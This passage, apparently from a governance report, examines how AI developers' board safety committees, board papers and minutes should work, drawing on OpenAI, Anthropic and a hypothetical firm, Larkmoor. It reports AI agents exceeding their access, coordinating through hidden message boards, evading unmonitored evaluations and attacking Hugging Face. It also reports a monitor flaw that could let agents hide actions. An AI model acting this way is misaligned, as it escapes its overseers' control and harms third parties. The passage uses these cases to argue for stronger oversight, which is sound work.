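The committee's terms are in a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on 15 September 2024. The consent, like the contract with the business, is not public. The memorandum quotes one passage from it, which puts the committee in charge of "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security practices in "model development and deployment".

The passage suggests that the committee oversees training as well as release, since training is part of development. But the memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt only releases. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", which could well include pausing a dangerous training run, but a manager who wanted to continue the run could argue otherwise. A power to halt only releases would not have prevented the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal evaluation.

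OpenAI also has not explained publicly what "safety and security" covers, as Not For Private Gain points out. The coalition wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A decision to reduce monitoring to free up computing power might not clearly fall within the committee's scope either, because managers could call it a budget decision. If managers decide which matters belong to the committee, they can narrow its powers without amending its terms of reference.

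The Preparedness Framework adds to the confusion because, as the coalition notes, it does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment. An employee who followed the published process would not learn of that power from it.

### Members, quorum and scope

Without a rule on membership, the chief executive can join the committee or fill it with allies. The obvious first step is to exclude employees. Larkmoor should probably also exclude directors appointed by its investors, because the funds they work for may need the launch to go ahead. The committee can still invite them to speak.

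A safety committee needs both independence and at least one member who can tell a good test from a bad one. The Federal Reserve's rules for large American banks require the board's risk committee to have an independent chair and at least one member with experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. When OpenAI made its committee independent, Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher among its four members. The committee now also includes Christiano, another machine-learning researcher, which should help if one of them is ill or makes a mistake.

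The quorum is the number of members who must attend for a vote to count. Delaware's default is a majority of the committee, but the board can lower it to one third. On a committee of three, the chief executive could then get a launch approved by one sympathetic director. Delaware bylaws may also let the members present choose another director to stand in for an absent member. Larkmoor's terms should set the quorum at two and allow only independent directors to stand in.

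The committee's scope needs to be defined by both a list and a general phrase. If Larkmoor's terms contained only a list, they would omit anything the drafters hadn't foreseen, just as its reserved-matters clause at first omitted restarting a test after a breakout. A general phrase alone would leave room for the argument that OpenAI has left open. It also helps to let any member bring the committee a matter they believe affects safety, without first having to prove that it does.

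The terms should also specify which committee leads when an issue concerns two of them. The memorandum requires OpenAI's business to have its own Audit and Risk Committee, in addition to the nonprofit's safety committee. If somebody stole a model's weights, each committee might reasonably assume that the other was handling the theft.

### The power to stop, and the means to use it

Larkmoor's committee needs a rule that no launch can happen without its approval, and a separate power to halt training runs and models already in use. If the committee cannot stop anything, its members can only argue, and resign if they lose. A power to delay for a fixed period is little better, since managers can wait it out. Committees take time to assemble, so a single member should be able to impose a short hold until the others can meet.

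A committee that depends on managers' summaries can do little with this power. At OpenAI, the committee's chair may attend all meetings of the business's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever that board regularly receives, and anything else it gets about safety and security. These rights are generous, but they depend on what managers choose to send the business's board, so they would not bring the chair a worrying test result that never went to that board.

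OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with "representatives" of its safety and security teams. An employee who thinks the tests were rushed is more likely to say so if the committee can choose whom to see and can meet them without their boss. Audit committees of companies listed in the United States already have a similar channel for accounting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud, requires them to have a way for employees to report concerns about the accounts confidentially and anonymously.

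The same act lets audit committees hire their own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay them the amount the committee sets. Without a similar rule, Larkmoor's safety committee would have to ask the chief executive to fund reviews of the chief executive's own work.

OpenAI's critics have concentrated on whether part-time directors can oversee the company's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that a committee made up only of such directors may be unable to do so. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. The criticism has more force here than it would for part-time directors at other large companies, because the committee must judge technical evidence that can change within days.

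Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a partial answer when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked about safety researchers, he said the business is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A nonprofit does not need its own laboratory, but a committee that checks the business's safety work needs some help from people who do not report to the business's managers.

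The memorandum offers a way to get that help. Under paragraph 13, the business must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but paragraph 13 does not mention the committee. The request has to come from the nonprofit, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the business's board.

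### Deadlines, reports and reviews

The committee needs a deadline for papers, as the full board does, and the notice period should start only when the papers are complete.

Larkmoor has 15 working days until its launch. If staff write the capability and safeguards reports in five days, the committee can have five days to read them and meet. If directors want the committee's conclusions in their board papers, the full board's notice period takes up the last five days. The schedule is feasible but has no spare days, so one late report would delay the launch. The chief executive should know that before announcing a date.

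Once a safety committee exists, other directors tend to treat safety as somebody else's job. A duty to report to the full board guards against this. The committee should promptly report any refusal or halt, and any member's disagreement with an approval.

Terms also go out of date, so the committee should review them every year. Such reviews are easy to neglect. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least annually, yet Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the text was 17 months old. OpenAI may have reviewed it without changing it, but outsiders cannot tell. An annual review is more useful if the committee records, for example, how often papers arrived late or managers refused a request for data.

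### Draft terms for Larkmoor

Larkmoor's board could adopt these terms:

1. The members are the three independent directors, at least one of whom must have worked in machine learning or in the safety of a hazardous industry.
2. Two members make a quorum, and a tied vote counts as a refusal. Only an independent director may stand in for a member, and the committee may not delegate its powers.
3. The committee's scope is every safety decision on the list of reserved matters, and any other matter that a member believes could affect the safety or security of the company's models.
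4. Managers may not carry out a decision on that list without the committee's recorded approval. If a model has reached a capability threshold, or tests come close to showing that it has, the full board must approve as well.
5. The committee may order managers to pause training or use, add safeguards, or withdraw a model, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. Any member may impose a hold of up to five working days.
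6. Members may see raw test results and speak to any employee in private. They meet the head of safety without other managers at every meeting.
7. The committee may hire advisers and repeat tests, and the company must provide the money and computing power that the committee reasonably decides it needs.
8. Members must have complete papers five working days before a vote.
9. The chair reports every decision to the next board meeting, and any refusal or halt within 24 hours, with any dissent.
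10. The committee reviews these terms each year. The board may change them, replace a member or override a refusal only by a majority that includes at least two independent directors.

Larkmoor would need to put item 10 in its charter or articles, for the reason given earlier.

If two of the independents refuse to approve the launch, the founders and investor appointees can call a board meeting, but their four votes alone cannot override the committee. They would also need the votes of the third independent and one of the two who refused. If the chief executive sends a ten-page summary instead of the test results, the five-day period does not start.

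These terms let two people block the company's main product, possibly for bad reasons, and investors may object to that. A committee that refused everything could ruin the company. The override partly addresses this risk, because it lets the board act once one objector changes their mind. Investors who find that too strict could require the committee to give written reasons for any refusal and reconsider it within a month.

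Even well-drafted terms cannot protect the committee from shareholders with enough votes to replace its members. Shareholders elect the directors, and in both Britain and Delaware a majority of votes can usually remove one. If Larkmoor's founders hold most of the votes, they can replace the independent directors and wait for the new committee to approve the launch.

### Anthropic, the European Code and the White House accord

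Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 names two members of a safety and risk committee. Under Delaware's default rule, a two-member committee needs both members for a quorum, so one illness can prevent a meeting. If the two disagree, no motion passes. A launch is then blocked if it needs the committee's approval, but can go ahead if the committee only has the power to halt it. Nasdaq requires a listed company's audit committee to have a written charter but has no equivalent rule for a safety committee, so listing does not settle which of these powers a safety committee has.

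The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets more organisational requirements than Nasdaq does. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. A developer can meet the oversight requirement by assigning oversight to a specific board committee or another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. Those responsible must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

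OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, although developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 is strongest on resources, which OpenAI's critics see as the main weakness of its committee. The commitment does not require that the board committee be able to veto releases.

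The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and designate the board committee.

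The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on the committee, which must oversee and receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Direct reports from outside auditors would help because the committee would no longer have to rely on managers' accounts of what the auditors found. But the clause does not give the committee power to order fixes or to hold back a model until managers have made them.

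The signatories said they were "committed" to these steps whether or not the law requires them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitment is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

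OpenAI could probably meet the clause with its existing committee. Google, Meta and xAI may have more to change, since their 2025 frameworks did not require them to tell the board about individual releases. But any of them could comply by giving an existing audit committee a quarterly report on AI controls, while managers continued to decide when to launch.

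## What the board is told before it decides

Larkmoor's safety committee has five working days to read its papers, starting once they are complete. But people who report to the chief executive write those papers, and three part-time directors may not notice what is missing, such as the result of a test they have never heard of.

### What OpenAI's old board did not hear

Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that its members learned about it on Twitter.

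Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then both directors, replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept the former directors' claims. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months.

That is a fair point about safety. Even Larkmoor's strict clause would probably not have required a vote on ChatGPT, because the head of safety could have certified that the underlying model was far below any threshold. But the launch transformed OpenAI's business, and directors who hear of such a launch afterwards can no longer ask beforehand whether it needs a closer look. A board should get advance notice of every launch, including those it does not vote on.

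Two other incidents involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. It was not a board of directors. Keach Hagey described both incidents in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. In her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint body had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

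Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint body's approval, and nobody told OpenAI's directors. One director found out when an employee stopped them in a hallway after a board meeting. Microsoft at first told *The New York Times* that the tests had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had used it without prior review.

Hagey's account does not settle whether Altman misled the directors about the three approvals or was mistaken. Taylor and Summers had already rejected, in general terms, the version of events given by the former directors. Either way, Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the original record. A board paper that relies on an approval should include a copy of it.

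### How a test result reaches the board

At Larkmoor, testers run the new model thousands of times on hacking tasks and describe the results in a report of perhaps 60 pages. The safety group reads it and writes four pages of advice, which the chief executive's office turns into a slide. The slide can mislead even if everyone is honest, because each author drops the details that seem least important, often starting with the doubts.

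NASA's managers missed a warning this way in January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit. A piece of foam had struck its wing, and engineers summarised the test data on a slide with a reassuring heading. Near the bottom, they noted that the foam was 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that the crew's lives were at risk.

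Directors should see a model's score beside the threshold and be told how hard the testers tried to raise that score and which version they tested. Developers often keep training a model after the first evaluations, so customers may receive a more capable version than the one in the report.

The safety group's advice should include any dissent. Suppose Larkmoor's group of eight votes five to three for release, and the three dissenters are the only members who work on cybersecurity. "The group recommends release" would be true, but most directors would want to know who disagreed. The dissenters should write their own paragraph, since the majority is unlikely to put their case well.

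Directors also need a list of incidents, including minor ones. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, and Financial Express listed the dates the company had discovered them. On 16 April, OpenAI found that agents had put their work on public file-hosting sites although their instructions were to use only local files. On 25 May, it found that one model had used an access key without authorisation, another had uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge, and others had exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal store for software. Each case looks fairly trivial alone, but a director who saw all four on one page might have noticed that models kept getting around the limits on their access.

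Staff find gaps in testing harder to report, because they have to write about something they did not do. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Not For Private Gain notes that the company has acknowledged these monitors "did not run on the evaluations" that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the board papers had listed unmonitored tests, a director could have asked why these evaluations were among them.

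The papers should also disclose who chose the launch date, what the company has promised customers and what a delay would cost. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Directors who saw only the test results would not have known about this disagreement, which affects how far they should trust those results.

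### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether warnings inside OpenAI reached people with the authority to act on them. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The table combines dates from both with those that Not For Private Gain collected and Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

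| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory | Nobody at the time |
| 25 May | OpenAI discovered the messages | One team, which did not understand their significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the agents | On-call staff, who decided that the evaluation could continue |
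| 4 July | The agents crashed Artifactory, and rebuilding it erased their messages | The staff who repaired it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | The staff running them |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nobody until about a week after the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Not known |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | Senior management and the SSC, which was overseeing the review |

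OpenAI has since accepted that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The clearest missed chance came on 27 June, when on-call staff made the decision to continue. Their judgement may have been reasonable given what they could see that day, but they might have decided differently if they had also seen the April and May discoveries.

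A company of Larkmoor's size gets security alerts all the time, and directors would learn nothing from receiving them all. Larkmoor's item 1(e) requires a board vote before staff resume a test after a model has broken out of its isolation, but staff who think they are repairing an ordinary server crash will not apply it. The rule needs a trigger that people can recognise before they understand the cause. Larkmoor could require staff to tell the head of safety within 24 hours about any unexplained contact between agents that should be isolated, or any second alert from the same evaluation. Managers who then wanted to resume the test without an explanation would have to tell the committee's chair first.

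OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to disclose whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier warnings before the attack, but the answer is still not public.

The outside investigators could explain in great detail what the agents did, but not what managers had done with the earlier warnings. OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that METR and Redwood reviewed came from 7 July or later. The May incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.

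There is better evidence that the committee hears about releases. In *Musk v. Altman*, Kolter said that the committee had made two formal requests for a delay and that there had been no pushback. No comparable evidence shows that it hears about internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

A lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against both the OpenAI Foundation and the business on 16 November 2026 may reveal more. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" from his investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed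 publicly. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the number is right, it would be useful to know how many of those incidents the SSC had heard about, and when.

### Internal audit and other independent channels

Directors who have no regular source of information of their own depend on private warnings that they may struggle to check. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, he testified that screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

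Many large companies have internal auditors who could check what the board is told. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should have them too. Internal auditors assess whether a company's risk management and controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and should be independent of senior management. They do not run the safety tests or decide on launches, so they would not be checking their own work.

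Schuett argues that AI risk is hard to manage. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and AI developers did not seem to follow the risk practices that other industries use. Auditors could help by finding safety practices that don't work, giving directors a more accurate picture of the risks and acting as a contact point for whistleblowers.

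At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked for a list of every cyber evaluation and checked which ones the monitors covered. This could have exposed the gap in monitoring before the attack, and it takes persistence more than expertise in machine learning.

But Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is probably the most serious at an AI developer, because there are few settled standards to audit against. A yearly audit plan could also easily miss something like the Hugging Face incident, which went from odd messages to an attack in two months. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not.

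A safety officer who reports to the committee can act faster. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board about any that were confirmed. Complaints about the officer could go to a director instead. But the officer also made release decisions jointly with the chief executive, and so might have to report on their own decision. Larkmoor's head of safety should therefore advise on launches but not approve them.

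California's AI safety law, SB 53, also gives some staff a way to reach the board. Large developers must let employees who work on safety risks report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director accused in it. The process does not cover an ordinary email to an executive, so the law alone would not have brought the two OpenAI employees' warnings to the board.

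Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, cites five people who said that security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board. The concerns included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. OpenAI says it protects its most sensitive projects with separate, restricted systems. A reporting channel cannot make directors act on warnings, though they may face legal liability if they ignore them.

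What the board is told also depends on whether staff are willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter to the SSC, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said they had acted within the company's norms, but the letter gives only their side, so the SSC could not judge from it whether the dismissals were fair. The committee could find out whether the remaining safety staff were afraid by talking to them in private.

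### Embedded assessors

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI also let METR and Redwood each place one researcher inside the company to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. It is unclear whether the SSC received the full report.

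On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms for four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
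- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is probably what a board most needs an outsider to check. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

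Worried employees also cannot easily raise concerns with the assessors. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

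Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Neither the terms that thezvi quotes nor the radio report mentions a right for assessors to take a finding directly to the board or the SSC. One argument for such a right is that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its White House accord commitments, including the one on auditors' reports to a board committee. But OpenAI could satisfy that commitment by having managers pass the reports on.

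A direct route would be easy to write into the assessors' contracts. It would be better still if the SSC chose the assessors and set their scope, because outsiders who depend on managers for access have a reason to be tactful. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but afterwards acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgements in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

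### Larkmoor's board paper

Larkmoor's head of safety should write the board paper on the launch, and the chief executive can add a page arguing for a different decision. With invented figures, the paper might contain the following:

1. Decision: whether to release the model to all customers on the announced date.
2. Recommendation: the head of safety recommends a four-week delay, with access for 40 vetted customers in the meantime. The chief executive wants to launch on the date.
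3. Test results: the model solved 58% of the hacking tasks, against a threshold of 50%. Its scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time.
4. Safeguards: outside testers got past them in six of 200 attempts, and the monitors caught four of the six.
5. Advice: the safety group voted five to three for launching on the date. The three dissenters, who are its only cybersecurity specialists, explain why in an annex.
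6. Incidents: staff have logged 11 since the last approval. In two of them a model reached a system that should have been closed to it, and staff cannot yet explain one of these.
7. Gaps: nobody has tested the model on tasks lasting more than a day.
8. Timetable: the sales team chose the date before testing began. A four-week delay would cost about $30 million.
9. What would change the recommendation: the head of safety would support a full launch if outside testers made 500 more attempts, got past the safeguards no more than twice, and the monitors caught them each time. The head of safety would oppose even the limited release if staff could not explain the open incident within a week.

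In item 9, the head of safety commits to a standard before the new results arrive. If the chief executive comes back a week later with better numbers, directors can compare them with that standard instead of arguing about whether they feel reassured. Stating the standard also makes the recommendation easier to challenge, since a director may think 500 attempts are too few, or agree with the chief executive that the delay is excessive.

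The chief executive's office may want to shorten the head of safety's paper. It can write its own summary, but the company secretary should send directors the full version that the head of safety signed, and keep the earlier drafts. A director could then find out whether anyone had asked for an unexplained incident to be removed.

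## Minutes: recording what was decided and why

Minutes are the formal record of what a board or committee considered and decided, and they may be the best evidence anyone has if a decision is later investigated. Suppose that two years after Larkmoor's directors read the head of safety's paper, met and voted, somebody uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. Investigators will ask what the board knew and what exactly it approved, and the directors will probably remember the meeting differently.

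Minutes record exactly what the board decided, so that managers cannot later treat a conditional approval as unconditional. They list the papers that directors saw and name anyone who voted against the decision or left the room because of a conflict of interest. They should also give each promised action an owner and a deadline, so that the board can check at its next meeting whether it was done.

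How much detail minutes should contain is a matter of judgement. An Australian judge wrote in 1991 that minutes seldom include reasons. In *Minutes of directors' meetings*, a legal opinion for two Australian governance institutes, Hogan-Doran and Gration (2025) think practice has changed, and that modern minutes should include the key points of discussion and, where appropriate, the reasons for a decision. They recommend more detail when a decision is important or risky, and when managers or directors have a personal interest in it. Both could easily apply to a decision to release an AI system, since the chief executive usually owns shares in the company.

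### What British law requires

Section 248 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to record minutes of all proceedings at its directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years. If it doesn't, every officer at fault commits an offence. The maximum fine is only £1,000, plus a smaller daily fine if the failure continues. Ten years may be too short for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because people could still be using the model after that.

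The Act does not define "proceedings". *Why board minutes matter*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, advises that the duty also covers informal board get-togethers, and that companies should minute any decisions taken at them. If Larkmoor's directors made the launch decision over dinner, the company secretary would still need to minute it.

Under section 249, minutes are evidence of what happened at a meeting once its chair, or the chair of the next one, has authenticated them. The law also presumes that the meeting was properly held unless someone proves otherwise. A director can still dispute the minutes, but will need evidence.

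British shareholders have a statutory right to inspect the minutes of shareholders' meetings, but not board minutes. To see those, they would normally have to sue and obtain them during the case. Delaware lets shareholders ask for board minutes before suing.

### How shareholders obtain minutes in Delaware

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a shareholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, meaning one related to their interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order inspection.

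The statute used to leave "books and records" undefined, and judges sometimes included emails. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder in Palantir, then an unlisted company, to see emails because Palantir had conducted some of the relevant business by email. The court indicated that a company with proper formal records would usually have to produce only those records.

Amendments in March 2025 replaced that approach with a list of documents. The list includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, records of other board action such as written consents, materials that directors received in connection with the actions they took, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the documents they want with reasonable particularity, and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose.

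If Larkmoor were a Delaware company, a shareholder could ask for the head of safety's paper as well as the minutes, because the board voted on it. If the directors had only heard a briefing and taken no action, the company could argue that the slides were not on the list of records shareholders can request.

If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might be emails or chat messages, as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. To get any other records outside the list, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

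Unfortunately, these rules seem to give companies a reason to keep vague minutes. A company with no minutes may have to hand over its messages, while one with two vague lines can say that it has minutes and resist any wider search. But vague minutes create a risk for directors, because Delaware judges have treated silence in the minutes as a sign that a board never discussed a danger, as in *Marchand* and *Boeing*.

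Anthropic is a listed Delaware company, so anyone who buys a share can make a section 220 demand. The minutes of OpenAI's SSC are harder to get because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. An investor in OpenAI's business could ask for the business's board minutes, but probably not the committee's. Even a successful demand does not make minutes public, since the company can impose reasonable confidentiality terms.

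### The James Hardie case

The Australian company James Hardie faced asbestos claims through two subsidiaries. On 15 February 2001 its board agreed to separate them from the group and set up a foundation to pay the claims. The next day the company told the stock exchange that the foundation had "sufficient funds to meet all legitimate compensation claims", which was untrue.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued in 2007. The minutes recorded that the chairman had tabled an announcement and that the board had approved it. The directors denied approving any announcement. Eight people who had attended the meeting gave evidence at the trial more than seven years later. None of them specifically remembered the board seeing or approving a draft.

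The High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Hellicar* (2012) details the minutes' obvious faults. The company's solicitors sent a first draft 55 minutes before the meeting began. The final version put the present value of the company's payments to the subsidiaries at A$65 million, although the board's slides gave A$72 million. It also named as the company's attorney a man the board had not appointed. The company missed the one-month deadline for entering the minutes in its minute book, so ASIC could not use the statutory presumption that they were accurate.

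The New South Wales Court of Appeal found the minutes' reliability "very much open to question" and ruled for the directors in 2010, partly because ASIC had not called the company's solicitor as a witness. The High Court reversed that ruling in May 2012. It reasoned that the minutes were evidence of what they recorded even without the presumption, and that mistakes elsewhere in them did not show this entry was false. The directors had also adopted the minutes as a correct record at their April meeting. In the court's view, they had offered nothing inconsistent with the entry being accurate.

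The directors had to explain why they had adopted minutes they now called false. One testified that he never read board minutes, and others said they had not read these carefully enough. This explanation did not help them and could have made their position worse. Australian law makes it an offence to authorise a false statement in a company's required records without taking reasonable steps to check it, and the court observed that the explanation might show the directors had not taken those steps.

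The James Hardie directors were liable for approving a misleading announcement, and signing off the minutes made that approval very hard to deny. According to Western Sydney University's *James Hardie litigation a staggering cost to the community*, five of the directors ended up with fines of A$25,000 and three-year bans from managing companies. Two directors based in the United States received fines of A$20,000 and shorter bans.

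Those two had joined by telephone and did not have a copy of the announcement. The trial judge held that they should have asked for one or abstained. The board's chairman normally summed up instead of holding a formal vote, and directors who said nothing counted as agreeing. Hogan-Doran and Gration quote a later judgment in the same litigation that calls such practices "dangerous unless supplemented by appropriate formality". The chair of Larkmoor's board should ask each director for a vote, including anyone on a video call.

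The case also depended on which document the board had approved. Staff edited the announcement after the meeting, and the company did not keep earlier drafts. ASIC obtained copies of the relevant draft from the company's solicitors and from a firm linked to a large shareholder. The directors argued that nobody would have edited a text the board had approved, but the High Court of Australia held that the wording of an approved text could still change, and that these edits had not changed the substance.

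It is harder to tell whether a change to an AI model is substantive. Another week of training can make a model much more capable while its name stays the same. Larkmoor's minutes should therefore identify the exact version, ideally by a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change.

*Hellicar* does not bind courts in Britain or Delaware, but directors there would be unwise to expect much more sympathy from their own courts. Larkmoor's directors should read the draft minutes while they still remember the meeting. The board can correct any errors in the draft, and it should record the change in the minutes of the meeting that approves it. A director who voted against the launch and then approves minutes that record a unanimous vote will struggle to prove the dissent later.

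### Two minutes of the same decision

Suppose Larkmoor's board adopts most of the head of safety's recommendation, with one director recused. A weak minute might read:

> The board discussed the safety of the new model and noted management's update.

A better one takes about 120 words:

> The board considered the head of safety's paper of 4 March on model L5 (hash in annex A), including the three specialists' dissent. One director appointed by an investor declared that her fund part-owns a proposed customer, and left the meeting for this item. The board refused a full launch because the model scored 58% against a threshold of 50% and one incident remains unexplained. By four votes to two, it approved access for 40 vetted customers, to start only after the head of safety confirms in writing that staff have explained the incident. The chief executive and the other founder voted against because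 they preferred a full launch, considering the monitoring adequate and delay costly. The head of safety will report on 500 further safeguard tests by 2 April.

A reader could use the two minutes to answer very different questions:

| Question asked later | Weak minute | Better minute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the board approve the launch? | Unclear, because "noted" is not a decision | It refused a full launch and approved limited access |
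| Which version did it approve? | No answer | The one identified in annex A |
| Did directors know that the model had crossed the threshold? | No answer | Yes |
| Did they know about the unexplained incident? | No answer | Yes, and they made access depend on an explanation |
| Who disagreed, and why? | No answer | Both founders, who wanted a full launch |
| Did anyone with a conflict vote? | No answer | One director declared a conflict and left |
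| What did staff still have to do? | No answer | Explain the incident and run 500 more tests |
| Were the tests any good? | No answer | No answer, though the paper may help |

The better minute could embarrass the company, because it would show that managers had broken a condition if customers got access before anyone had explained the incident. For the same reason, it is useful to the board, which can ask for the head of safety's written confirmation at its next meeting.

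The minute does not record who asked which question or how long the discussion lasted. Hogan-Doran and Gration think minutes usually need not name a director who challenges management, although a director can ask the board to record a contribution. They advise directors who dissent or abstain to make sure the minutes record it, and the minutes should also give the majority's reasons.

### Arguments for saying less

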